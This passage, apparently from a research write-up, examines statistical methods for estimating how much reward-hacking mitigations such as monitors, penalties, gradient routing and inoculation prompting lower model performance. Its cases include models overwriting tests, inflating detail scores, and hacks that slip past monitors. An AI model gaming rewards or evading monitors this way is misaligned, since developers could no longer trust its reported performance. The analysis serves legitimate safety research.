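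Flipping labels also changes missed hacks and false alarms at the same time. Ward and colleagues varied only the misses in their toy tasks, by flagging each detectable hack with probability 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%. Gradient routing led to less hacking than penalties at every probability, and often reduced it substantially even at 10%, but its true score was often lower.

### Mixing hackable and unhackable prompts

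Researchers can mix prompts that allow hacks with prompts that don't in one run, instead of training separate models. Ward and colleagues did this in a version of Countdown where only half of the prompts allow hacks. On the other half, the reward ignores any changes to the test or the given numbers, and the prompt includes an instruction to that effect.

Making half of the prompts unhackable made the mitigations look much more alike. When every prompt was hackable, inoculation prompting had a lower true score than gradient routing, and two of the three unmitigated runs collapsed. When half were unhackable, all the methods reached roughly the same true score, and inoculation prompting prevented hacks as well as gradient routing did. Even a model that hacked at every opportunity could learn arithmetic from the unhackable half. The cost of a mitigation therefore depends on the share of hackable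 prompts, and a test in which every prompt is hackable may overstate that cost for a developer whose training prompts are mostly unhackable.

The unhackable prompts share a model, seed and training step with the hackable ones, but using them as a control group assumes no interference, meaning that the outcome for one unit does not depend on the treatment of the others. *Planning of Experiments* (Cox, 1958) sets out this requirement. Prompts in the same run violate it because every update changes the parameters that the model uses for all of them.

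Training on hackable prompts can affect performance on unhackable ones, and vice versa. In the harder version of the sorting task, hacking spread to the unhackable prompts and kept the model from learning to sort. Practice on unhackable prompts can also improve performance on hackable ones. Ward and colleagues used unhackable prompts as the extra practice for gradient routing in their toy tasks, so they could not rule out that the practice, rather than the routing, produced the gains.

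An invented example shows how far this can distort the result. Suppose that researchers train models with three different shares of hackable prompts and measure the true score on each kind of prompt:

| Share of hackable prompts in training | True score on unhackable prompts | True score on hackable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | – |
| 50% | 18% | 15% |
| 100% | – | 8% |

Within the mixed run, the loophole seems to lower performance by 3 points (18 − 15), but comparing the two unmixed runs gives a drop of 13 points (21 − 8). The mixed-run comparison misses 3 points because hacking also lowered performance on the unhackable prompts (21 − 18), and another 7 because honest practice raised performance on the hackable ones (15 − 8).

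Vaccine researchers face the same problem, because vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours. *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) analyses a design in which researchers randomly assign whole groups to different levels of vaccination, then randomly choose who gets the vaccine within each group. Comparing unvaccinated people across groups gives the spillover, and comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within a group gives the direct effect.

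For reward hacking, each training run serves as a group. Researchers would assign runs to different shares of hackable prompts, then choose at random which problems are hackable in each run. Random choice matters because hackable and unhackable prompts often differ in content, as in the toy addition task, where only sums above 1,000 are hackable. Ward and colleagues trained on Countdown with 50% and 100% hackable prompts but not with 0%, so their results can't show how much hacking harmed learning on the unhackable half. Wichers and colleagues used clean, half-hacked and fully hacked data in their coding experiment. Researchers could repeat those three shares in reinforcement learning, with and without the mitigation. These six arms would show how the cost changes with the share of hackable prompts.

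## Statistical adjustment and comparison of training curves

A patched twin requires new training runs, which a developer can't always afford. After a large production run, the developer may have only the mitigated model, some saved copies from earlier in its training (checkpoints), and a few models that other projects trained in clean environments. The developer then has to estimate the missing score of a model from the patched twin, Y(0, x_hack, 0), from the scores of these available models.

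Economists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they study a policy or treatment that nobody assigned at random. Four of their methods suit training runs: adjustment for measured features, difference-in-differences, synthetic control and negative controls. None of the mitigation studies described so far uses these methods to correct a clean baseline, so the evidence on their reliability comes from other fields, and the training examples below are invented.

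### Adjusting for measured features

The most familiar correction uses features that the developer can measure in every environment, such as the difficulty of the problems or the length of the prompts:

adjusted cost = m(x_hack) − true score of the mitigated model

Here m(x) is the average true score of clean models trained in environments with the measured features x. There are three common ways to estimate m(x_hack):

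- Regression fits an equation that predicts a clean model's score from the features, then applies it to the features of the hackable environment.
- Matching averages the clean runs whose features are closest to those of the hackable environment.
- Weighting averages all the clean runs but gives more weight to some, so that their average features equal those of the hackable environment.

In the running example, the clean reference model solved 24% of the test problems and the mitigated model 19%. Suppose the untrained model solves 40% of the training problems in the clean environment and 25% in the hackable one. A second clean environment, from an older project, has a base pass rate of 20%, and the model trained there scored 20% on the same test. A regression line through the two clean runs rises by 0.2 points of score for each point of pass rate. It predicts a score of 21% at the hackable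 environment's pass rate, so the adjusted cost is 2 points. Weighting the older run by three quarters and the clean reference by one quarter matches the hackable environment's pass rate of 25% and gives the same score of 21%. Matching on the nearest environment would use only the older run, giving a cost of 1 point.

All three methods rely on two assumptions, which *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) explains in detail. The first, unconfoundedness, means here that hackable and clean environments with the same measured features would have the same average score if neither had a loophole or a mitigation. The second, overlap, means that some clean environments must resemble the hackable ones. If every clean environment has easier problems, regression still produces an estimate, but only by extending the fitted line beyond the data.

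The developer should also adjust only for features that were fixed before training. For example, the mitigation may change the length of the model's answers late in training, so adjusting for that length could remove part of the cost from the estimate.

Difficulty is an obvious feature to include. Wong and colleagues ran coding experiments with hard, medium and easy problem sets, which had base pass rates of 20%, 38% and 49%. Easier training problems made hacking less common, and even the runs that hacked ended about 4 points higher on the easy set than on the hard one (p = 0.03). Because hacking started later on the easy set, it might have had less time to lower scores. To check this, they extended the easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps, and neither the hacking rates nor the scores changed much.

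Dividing the 4 points by the 29-point difference in pass rate gives about 0.14 points of score per point of pass rate. This ratio comes from models that hacked, so it combines what models learn from easier problems with how much hacking harms them. Only the effect of learning belongs in m(x), so it would be a mistake to use the ratio as a regression slope. Wong and colleagues report clean runs only for the hard set, so their results show that difficulty matters but not how large the correction should be.

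The small number of runs is also a problem. Each run counts as one observation, however many problems it contains, because the environment affects the whole run. Repeating a run with new seeds reduces noise but doesn't add an environment. With five clean environments and four measured features, a regression can fit the five average scores exactly and still badly predict the score in a sixth environment.

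### How adjustment compared with a randomised experiment

The best-known test of these methods used data from the National Supported Work demonstration, a job-training programme in the United States. The programme offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and recipients were chosen at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde kept the participants' data but replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys, then checked whether statistical adjustment could recover the experiment's result.

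Statistical adjustment mostly could not reproduce the experimental result. As Imbens and Xu recount, the experiment showed that the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. The estimates that used survey data varied widely, and many were large and negative. The groups were very different to begin with. Participants had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned averages of $14,000 and $19,000.

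Dehejia and Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They studied the men whose 1974 earnings were also available and used the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the treated group. They compared participants only with survey respondents who had similar scores and came close to the experimental estimate for these men, $1,794. But Smith and Todd (2001, 2005) found that such methods did not recover the experimental result for LaLonde's original sample of men.

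Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with modern methods. In the table, "trimmed" means they first removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which also changes the experimental benchmark.

| Comparison group | Experimental estimate | Simple difference | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | all positive, several close to the benchmark |
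| Current Population Survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | centred on the benchmark |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | all negative |

Trimming made the methods agree more closely with each other, but in the last row they estimated a loss where the experiment had found a small gain. The errors there are too large to rule out chance. A placebo test gives stronger evidence of a problem. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training took place, so the correct answer is zero. Every method gave a large negative number in both surveys. Adjusting for the remaining characteristics had therefore not made the groups comparable, and the good results in the first two rows may be partly luck.

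This is a serious concern for reward hacking because loopholes do not occur at random. A carelessly built environment is more likely to have a loophole, but also vague prompts or wrong tests, so models would learn less from it even with the loophole closed. Problem difficulty and prompt length do not capture this carelessness, so the adjusted cost would still include some of its effect and would probably be too high.

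Adjustment can work better with a long record of earlier outcomes. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a study of lottery winners that had six years of earnings from before the win, and those data passed the placebo tests. A developer can build a similar record for a training run by testing checkpoints from before the mitigation began.

### Difference-in-differences on learning curves

A developer who has such checkpoints can compare how much two models improved, instead of where they ended. Suppose the developer switches the mitigation on at step 80, before hacking emerges, and tests both models at that step and at the end of training:

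| | Step 80 | End of training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 18% | 24% | 6 points |
| Mitigated | 15% | 19% | 4 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is:

cost = (24 − 18) − (19 − 15) = 2 points

The naive cost is 5 points, but the mitigated model was 3 points behind before the mitigation started, so the method attributes those 3 points to the environment. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the loophole and the mitigation, the model in the hackable environment would also have gained 6 points after step 80 and finished at 21%.

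The comparison needs an early period with neither mitigation nor hacking. In *Steering RL Training*, the model discovered the hack after roughly 80 to 100 steps, so the developer would have to start the mitigation by about step 80. Hacking began later on the easy problems of Wong and colleagues, so using those would allow a longer early period. The estimate covers only a mitigation that begins at step 80, so it leaves out any performance loss the mitigation would have caused during the first 80 steps.

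If a mitigation runs from step 0, as the monitors of Wong and colleagues did, the early scores already include its effect. Suppose it had lowered the mitigated model's score by 1 point by step 80, so that the model would otherwise have been at 16%. Without the mitigation, the model would then have gained 6 points and finished at 22%, making the real cost 3 points. Difference-in-differences would still give 2 points, because it counts the first point as part of the environment difference. Using step 0 as the starting point does not help, because both runs begin from the same model, so the starting scores cancel and leave the naive cost of 5 points.

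Choosing when to switch on the mitigation can also bias the result. Economists call a version of this problem Ashenfelter's dip. People often enter job training after a temporary fall in earnings, and part of their later recovery would have happened anyway. Similarly, a developer who switches on a monitor because the score has just dropped may attribute an ordinary recovery to the monitor, and so underestimate how much the monitor lowers the score.

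### Why learning curves are rarely parallel

Trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. Researchers often analyse percentages as log-odds, the logarithm of the share of successes divided by the share of failures. The clean model's rise from 18% to 24% is a gain of 0.364 in log-odds. Adding the same gain to the mitigated model's 15% gives 20.2% rather than 21%, so the estimated loss from the mitigation is 1.2 points instead of 2. The data cannot show which scale is right. The two estimates differ because the models had different scores at step 80, which is also why the developer needed the correction.

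Learning curves also tend to rise quickly and then flatten, which can give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose both environments would eventually bring a model from 12% to 24%. A model in the clean environment covers half of the remaining distance every 40 steps, while a model in the patched twin needs 80.

| | Step 0 | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 12% | 18% | 21% | 24.0% |
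| Patched twin | 12% | 15.5% | 18% | 23.6% |
| Gap | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.4 |

Suppose the mitigation prevents all hacking without hurting performance, so that the mitigated model follows the twin's curve exactly. From step 80 onwards, the clean model gains 3.0 points and the mitigated model gains 5.6. A difference-in-differences estimate would show a 2.6-point improvement from the mitigation, but the mitigated model gained more only because it had more left to learn. The naive comparison would be off by only 0.4 points. On the log-odds scale, the difference-in-differences error is slightly larger, at almost 3 points.

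The method is therefore most useful when both curves are at a similar stage at step 80, or when the difference between them is likely to persist. It's a poor choice when one environment simply teaches the same skill faster.

### Testing for parallel trends

Researchers who use this method usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the intervention. In the last example, the gap grew by 2.5 points in the first 40 steps and by only 0.5 in the next 40. A developer who looked only at steps 40 to 80 would probably accept the curves as parallel, but the gap began to close right afterwards. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that even exactly parallel trends before an intervention do not guarantee parallel trends afterwards.

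The checks are also weak. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined 12 papers from leading economics journals and calculated, for each, the bias that would result if the groups were drifting apart steadily at a rate the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's reported effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

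Noise is likely to be a problem for training runs too. With one answer to each of 238 test problems, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A developer with a single production run could easily miss a drift of 1 or 2 points, a drift as large as the cost in the example. More answers per problem and more test problems would reduce this error.

In most of the papers Roth studied, the average bias was also larger among simulated results that passed the test than among all results. For example, suppose the clean model is pulling ahead for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. The test is more likely to miss this if chance makes the measured gap at step 80 too small. The developer subtracts that gap from the final one, so the error raises the estimated cost even further.

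*Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) defends a modified version of the check and derives confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples after the data pass a preliminary test. The intervals depend on the assumption that if early departures from parallel trends are below a chosen limit, later departures are no worse. This assumption may be reasonable for many policies, but saturating curves can violate it. In the example, the gap changed by 0.5 points between steps 40 and 80 and by 2.6 points afterwards.

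Roth recommends that researchers calculate how large a drift their test could miss and use what they know about the subject to judge how trends might differ. A developer with several clean environments can also apply difference-in-differences to each pair of clean runs. No mitigation was active in any of them, so every estimate should be near zero. If the estimates typically range from −3 to +3 points, an estimated cost of 2 points in the mitigated run is weak evidence of a real cost.

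### Synthetic control

A developer with several clean runs can also combine them into a better comparison than any single run. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with German reunification in 1990. No single country resembled West Germany closely enough, so Abadie and his colleagues built a "synthetic" West Germany from 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. Average income per person for 1981–90 was $15,802 in the synthetic West Germany and $15,809 in the real one. The plain average of the 16 candidate countries was $13,669. The income gap that opened between the real and synthetic West Germany after 1990 is the estimated effect of reunification.

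For training runs, the candidates would be clean runs in other environments, all starting from the same model and taking the same test. The estimated cost at step t is:

cost(t) = w₁C₁(t) + w₂C₂(t) + … + w_J C_J(t) − M(t)

C₁ to C_J are the learning curves of the clean runs, and M is that of the mitigated run. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. The developer chooses them so that the mixture follows M as closely as possible before the mitigation begins. In this invented example, that happens at step 80:

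| | Weight | Step 40 | Step 80 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.4 | 15% | 18% | 24% |
| Clean environment B | 0.6 | 12.5% | 13% | 19% |
| Clean environment C | 0 | 17% | 21% | 23% |
| Mixture | | 13.5% | 15% | 21% |
| Mitigated | | 13.5% | 15% | 19% |

The mixture matches the mitigated model at both early steps and finishes 2 points ahead. This comparison assumes that a mixture with the right early curve would also have the right late one. It doesn't require the mitigated model to gain as many points as the clean reference.

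A good match may not exist. If the mitigated model learned more slowly than every clean model, no weighted average could follow its curve. Abadie advises against using the method when the early fit is poor. A good match can also occur by chance, especially with few early measurements, much noise and many candidates. Two early scores, as in the table, are too few for a real application. Testing more checkpoints helps, although neighbouring checkpoints come from nearly the same model, so each adds less information than an independent measurement would.

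Averages of very different environments can also behave unlike any real one. For example, a researcher might combine the fast clean curve from earlier (12%, 18%, 21%, 24%) with the curve from an environment so hard that its model stays at 12% throughout. Weights of two thirds and one third give 16% at step 40 and 18% at step 80, within half a point of the patched twin. But the mixture finishes at 20%, while the twin reaches 23.6%. A mitigation that doesn't lower performance would therefore seem to raise it by 3.6 points. Abadie calls this interpolation bias and recommends restricting the candidates to those that resemble the treated case. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) points out that this leaves researchers considerable freedom in choosing candidates, so their choice may affect the result.

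Researchers also have to decide which early measurements the mixture should match. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) simulated data with no true effect and analysed them in seven common ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of the seven would produce a false positive was as high as 14% with 12 early measurements and about 13% with 400. When the early period was long, limiting the options to those that use many of the early measurements greatly reduced the problem. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) compared the default procedures in the statistics programs R and Stata and found that the choice of program could also change the results substantially, especially when the candidates did not fully overlap with the treated case.

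Because the weights depend only on the early curve, the developer can guard against such searching by choosing the candidates, calculating the weights and recording them at step 80, before anyone knows the final scores.

To judge whether a gap is unusual, Abadie and his colleagues repeat the procedure on every candidate as if it had received the treatment. For each case, they divide the mixture's error after the intervention by its error before. If the treated case has the largest ratio, the p-value is 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of candidates. With the three clean environments in the table, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 environments. Few developers will have that many comparable clean environments, so this test will rarely provide strong evidence that a mitigation reduced performance.

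The candidates must also come from separate runs. Production training often mixes many environments in one run, and the mitigation can affect the clean tasks in that run too, so their curves would be poor controls.

### Negative controls

The last approach checks for bias by measuring an outcome that the treatment should not affect. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) defines a negative control outcome as one associated with the unmeasured difference between the groups but not affected by the treatment. For example, a flu vaccine should not prevent broken bones. If vaccinated people break fewer bones, they were probably healthier or more careful than other people, and a simple comparison would exaggerate how well the vaccine prevents flu. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) describes an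 apparent vaccine effect on such an outcome as compelling evidence of potential bias. The 1975 earnings in LaLonde's data can be used the same way, because later training could not have changed them.

For a reward-hacking mitigation, the negative control would be a skill that the loophole cannot affect. In the coding task, this might be predicting what a short program prints. Clear prompts and well-chosen problems could improve this skill along with problem solving, but overwriting a test function does not help with it. If the clean model does better than the mitigated one on this skill, the environments probably differ in some way that affects learning.

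*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) explains that researchers have mainly used negative controls to detect bias, while newer methods also try to remove it. The simplest correction subtracts one gap from the other:

adjusted cost = (gap on the main task) − (gap on the control skill)

If the clean model leads by 5 points on the main task and by 3 on the control skill, the adjusted cost is 2 points. This is difference-in-differences with a second skill in place of an earlier checkpoint, so a developer can also use it when the mitigation ran from step 0. It assumes that the difference between the environments affects both skills by the same number of points. More complex methods relax this assumption by using a pair of negative controls, but some of their own assumptions also can't be tested. *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions*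 (2022) calculates the bias in their estimates when those assumptions fail.

The main difficulty with training runs is finding a control skill that the mitigation does not affect. Flu antibodies have nothing to do with broken bones, but all of a language model's skills depend on largely the same parameters. If a monitor's false alarms slow down learning in general, the model will also learn the control skill more slowly. Suppose that the monitor causes 1 of the 3 points lost on the control skill and the environments cause the other 2. The monitor would then have lowered the main-task score by 5 − 2 = 3 points, but the corrected estimate would be 5 − 3 = 2 points.

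A more distant skill, such as recalling historical dates, reduces this risk but makes the check less informative, because both models might score the same on dates even if one had trained on much better coding problems. A gap on the control skill is therefore a good reason to distrust the naive cost, but the absence of a gap is reassuring only if the differences that worry the developer would have affected that skill.

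### Repeating LaLonde's test on training runs

Researchers could use LaLonde's approach to test how well these methods work for reward hacking. They would build a patched twin for a small model, measure the target cost, and see which methods come close to it without using the twin's scores. Wong and colleagues' coding environment is publicly available and suits this test well. Ten runs in the twin and ten clean runs on each of the two easier problem sets would take about 240 to 360 hours on one GPU. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control would also require runs in which the mitigation starts late.

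If a method missed the target cost by 3 points on the small model, a developer would have little reason to trust it to measure a 2-point cost in a production run. Success on the small model would be weaker evidence, because a larger model may learn at a different speed and discover the hack at a different time, which would change the curves that the method compares.

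## Dropping the runs or attempts that hacked

The methods so far are meant to improve the comparison model's score. A developer could instead take a shortcut and change the mitigated arm, by dropping the runs that ended in hacking and comparing only the rest with the patched twin. The remaining runs seem to show how much the mitigation lowers performance when it works.

Dropping the runs that hacked seems a natural shortcut because coding runs tend to fall into two groups. In the December 2025 experiments, most mitigated runs either never hacked or ended with hacks in 40–60% of answers. Wong and colleagues later sorted their coding runs into successes and failures. They counted a run as a failure if its hacks outnumbered its correct answers or if it collapsed, meaning it solved fewer than half as many problems as the untrained model.

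### Two costs from the same ten runs

Suppose a developer trains ten mitigated seeds. Four end in hacking with a true score of 8%, the six honest runs average 23%, and the model from the patched twin averages 21%. Four failures in ten is realistic, since Wong and colleagues saw the same rate when they screened with perfect labels.

| Mitigated runs included | Average true score | Cost relative to the twin |
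|---|---|---|
| All ten | (4 × 8 + 6 × 23) / 10 = 17% | 4 points |
| The six honest runs | 23% | −2 points |

With all the runs included, the mitigation lowers performance. Without the hacked runs, it seems to improve the model.

### Why the honest runs are not comparable

Randomly assigning seeds to the arms makes the arms comparable at the start of training. Hacking emerges later, and the mitigation affects which runs hack. Selecting runs by something the treatment could have changed causes post-treatment bias.

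If a seed puts many hard problems early in training, the model might learn slowly and produce few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. With such a seed, the model would probably hack more often, since Wong and colleagues found less hacking with easier problems. It would probably also score lower in the patched twin.

Suppose the six seeds that did not hack under the mitigation score 24% in the twin and the other four score 16.5%, so the twin's average is still 21%. On the six seeds, the mitigation lowered the score from 24% to 23%, a cost of 1 point. The shortcut gives a cost of −2 points because it subtracts the six seeds' 23% from the twin's average over all ten, which includes the four lower-scoring seeds.

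In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) deliberately produced a similar reversal. They showed 1,234 people a short biography of a judge and told a random subset that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who placed themselves close to her politically, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The mention of Trump had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. About a quarter of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals had the same problem, because they dropped cases using criteria that the treatment might have affected.

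Even when two mitigations fail equally often, their remaining runs may not be comparable. For example, each might fail on four of ten seeds, but on different seeds.

Comparing only the runs that did hack causes the same problem. Among Wong and colleagues' hacked runs, those trained on easier problems did 4 points better than those trained on harder ones. The problem could affect this difference because a smaller share of runs hacked on the easy set than on the hard one. If the easy-set runs that hacked were the ones that had learned least, the 4 points understate the benefit of easier problems.

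### Dropping attempts or problems

A developer can make the same mistake within a single model's test results. Suppose two models each attempt 200 problems once. The model from the patched twin solves 42 of them (21%) and the mitigated model solves 38 (19%), so the mitigation lowers the solve rate by 2 percentage points. The mitigated model tries to hack on 50 of the problems and solves none of those.

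| Problems included | Twin | Mitigated | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 for both models | 42/200 = 21% | 38/200 = 19% | 2 points |
| Hacked problems dropped for the mitigated model only | 42/200 = 21% | 38/150 = 25.3% | −4.3 points |
| The same 50 problems dropped for both models | 39/150 = 26% | 38/150 = 25.3% | 0.7 points |

The rule in the last row favors the mitigated model, even though both models face the same 150 problems. A hack in the coding task is a wrong solution by definition, so the rule removes 50 failures from the mitigated model's results. The twin's model had solved three of those problems, and the rule removes these successes too.

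In the biography task, Wong and colleagues classify a text as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20. Dropping the hacks would therefore raise the average correctness of almost any model that produced some, regardless of the mitigation's effect. In medical chat, even the untrained model sometimes agrees with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, so there may be no hack-free runs to keep. The researchers report the rate of hacking for this task, not the share of runs that hacked.

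A developer who wants results for only some of the problems can choose them using information from before training, such as whether the untrained model ever solved each one. Montgomery and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups of people in the same way.

### Grouping seeds by what they would do in both arms

Principal stratification is a sounder way to compare honest runs. It groups cases by what would happen to them under both conditions, so the treatment can't move a case from one group to another. The statisticians Frangakis and Rubin introduced it under that name in 2002. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, applied it to trials that measure quality of life when some patients die before it can be measured. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* (2026) calls the four groups always-survivors,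 protected, harmed and never-survivors.

Suppose 40% of training runs in a hackable environment stay honest without the mitigation, as on the easy coding problems, and 60% stay honest with it. The table shows two ways to divide the seeds that fit these totals.

| Group | Without the mitigation | With the mitigation | Share if the mitigation never causes hacking | Share if the two outcomes are independent |
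|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | honest | honest | 40% | 24% |
| Protected | hacks | honest | 20% | 36% |
| Harmed | honest | hacks | 0% | 16% |
| Always hacking | hacks | hacks | 40% | 24% |

The always-honest seeds allow a fair comparison because neither run hacks and both arms contain the same seeds. The difference between their scores in the two arms would be close to the mitigation's overhead, and measuring it would not require a patched twin. But the honest runs in the mitigated arm also include the protected seeds, and we can't separate the two groups using scores alone.

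*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that such an effect applies to an unknown subset, which may be small or empty, so its role in decisions is unclear. With reward hacking, the subset can easily be small or empty. Every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' hard problems hacked, so there is no sign of an always-honest group on those problems.

In the medical case, a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure, so researchers must either restrict the comparison or change the question. A hacked run, however, still has a true score (8% in the example), so a developer can include it in the average.

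### Bounds from trimming

A developer who still wants the cost among always-honest seeds can use a method from economics to calculate the range in which it must lie. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) studied a randomised experiment on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. Four years after random assignment, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group were employed.

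Lee assumed that the programme had put some people into work and kept nobody out of it. Under that assumption, the extra workers made up about 6.8% of those employed in the programme group. Removing the lowest-paid 6.8% gives the highest possible average wage for the people who would have worked anyway, and removing the best-paid 6.8% gives the lowest. The effect on their wages was therefore between roughly −2% and +9%.

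The same method works for the ten mitigated runs and the patched twin. If the patch works, no run hacks in the twin, so the six honest mitigated runs are exactly the always-honest seeds. Their average is 23%. What remains unknown is how those six seeds would score in the twin, so the developer trims the twin's runs by

(100% − 60%) / 100% = 40%, or four runs out of ten.

Suppose the twin's ten scores are 15, 16, 17, 18, 21, 21, 24, 25, 26 and 27%. The average is 18% without the top four and 24% without the bottom four. The cost among always-honest seeds is therefore between 18 − 23 = −5 and 24 − 23 = 1 percentage points, before allowing for the small number of runs, so we can't tell from these data whether the mitigation helped or harmed those seeds. Lee's range was much narrower because the two employment rates were close.

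Unlike researchers in medicine and economics, a developer can use the same ten seeds in both arms and look up the twin scores for the six runs that stayed honest. This replaces the range with a single estimate, such as the 1 point in the earlier example. The estimate may not apply to a new set of seeds, because some of the honest runs may have avoided the hack through lucky sampling that their counterparts in the twin did not share.

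### Can a mitigation make a run fail?

Lee's assumption that the treatment pushes everyone in the same direction, if it affects them at all, is called monotonicity. It holds almost automatically against a patched twin, because a mitigated run can't be more honest than a run that never hacks. Between mitigated and unmitigated runs in the hackable environment, it would mean that the mitigation never causes a failure. There are several reasons to doubt this:

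- Screening can give missed hacks more influence. In one run from December 2025, the monitor removed more than half of the attempts, so the few hacks it missed had a larger effect on each update.
- Researchers may choose inoculation prompts that make the untrained model hack more. A model that would never have found the hack could learn it from the prompt and keep using it afterwards.
- Heavy penalties can make a run collapse. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the monitor's score and gave it twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed.
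- Any change to training alters which attempts the model happens to write. If that made the two outcomes independent, as in the last column of the table above, 16% of seeds would hack only with the mitigation, even though it lowered the overall hacking rate from 60% to 40%.

The last reason applies even to a well-designed mitigation, so monotonicity is unlikely to hold exactly for individual seeds. Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable with data on only the outcome, the treatment and who was employed. But a developer can test it by running the same seeds with and without the mitigation, and a single seed that fails only with the mitigation disproves it.

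Bounds are sometimes possible without monotonicity. As Lee explains, Zhang and Rubin showed in 2003 that the shares of observed cases in the two arms must add up to more than 100%. Honest shares of 40% and 60% add up to exactly 100%, so there might be no seed that stays honest in both arms, and the method gives no bounds. If the mitigation kept 90% of runs honest, at least 30% of seeds would be honest in both arms. The developer would then have to trim one of every four honest unmitigated runs and two of every three honest mitigated runs. The resulting range would probably be too wide to detect a cost of 1 or 2 points.

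Dropping collapsed runs because they look like technical accidents can also hide harm caused by a mitigation. Only 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 runs collapsed, but leaving out the ones in the heavy-penalty arm would have hidden the main harm that the penalty caused. Not every collapse comes from a monitor. Two of the 12 happened when the reward gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and one of those was in the clean environment. Reporting collapsed and hacked runs separately also helps, because a collapse may call for a lighter penalty and hacking for a heavier one.

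### When a developer may discard failed runs

Both costs from the ten-seed example have a legitimate use. The cost of 4 points is the expected loss for a developer who will train once and use whatever model results. The cost of −2 points applies to the final model of a developer who can recognise a failed run, discard it and train again until one succeeds. It doesn't measure the mitigation's effect on learning, and it leaves out the resources spent on failed runs.

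With a 60% chance of success, a developer needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, runs on average to get an honest one. At the 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run that Wong and colleagues report, that is about 13 to 20 hours per usable model. A fair comparison gives the twin the same computing time. Its developer could train a second run two-thirds of the time and keep the better of the two. With the ten twin scores above, the better of two runs averages 23.6%, so the expected score is:

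1/3 × 21% + 2/3 × 23.6% ≈ 22.7%

The mitigated model's apparent advantage falls from 2 points to about 0.3. Stopping failed runs early would reduce the computing needed for retries. If the developer could recognise each failure halfway through training, producing an honest model would take, on average, about 1.33 times the computing of one full run.

This comparison depends on identifying the hacked runs. If the developer missed one of the four and kept it with the six honest ones, the average would be (6 × 23 + 8) / 7 = 20.9%, and the 2-point gain would become a 0.1-point loss. The monitor used in training is a poor choice for this check, because the surviving hacks are the ones it tends to miss. A different monitor may not be much better. Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on runs trained against the Qwen3 235B judge and found that the three judges' accuracy had fallen by 30–34%,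 although the model had never trained against them. Rerunning the original tests is more reliable when the developer already knows the loophole.

The developer should also set the rule for discarding runs before seeing the scores, apply it to every arm, and report how many runs it removed. The figure of −2 points doesn't help a company that can afford only one large training run, because in the example that company has a 60% chance of getting a model that scores about 23% and a 40% chance of getting one that scores 8%.

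## Which score counts as performance

The costs so far have all been differences between true scores, which by definition give no credit for the hack. The scores researchers actually use may still reward it. The test prompts may also resemble one arm's training more than another's, and a single run may count as both a success and an exploit. Any of these problems can distort the measured cost, even when the comparison model comes from a perfect patched twin.

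### Scores that still reward the hack

If a score gives credit for hacks, the error depends on which arm hacks more:

measured cost = true cost + (credit for hacks in the reference arm − credit for hacks in the mitigated arm)

An unmitigated reference usually hacks more than the mitigated model, so if hacks count toward the score, the mitigation seems to reduce performance more than it does. A hack-free reference hacks less than the mitigated model, which makes the reduction look too small. This error would be very large in the coding task if the loophole stayed open during testing. In *Steering RL Training*, about 93% of the unmitigated models' answers would have passed whichever tests the grader ran, but at most 21% were correct.

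Few researchers would make that mistake with overwritten tests. It is easier to make when performance is a sum of several good qualities and the hack inflates one of them, as in the biography task. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their total score there does not specifically penalise the hack. The components show what it hides:

| | Before training | Clean | Unmitigated | Best judge | Best probe |
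|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
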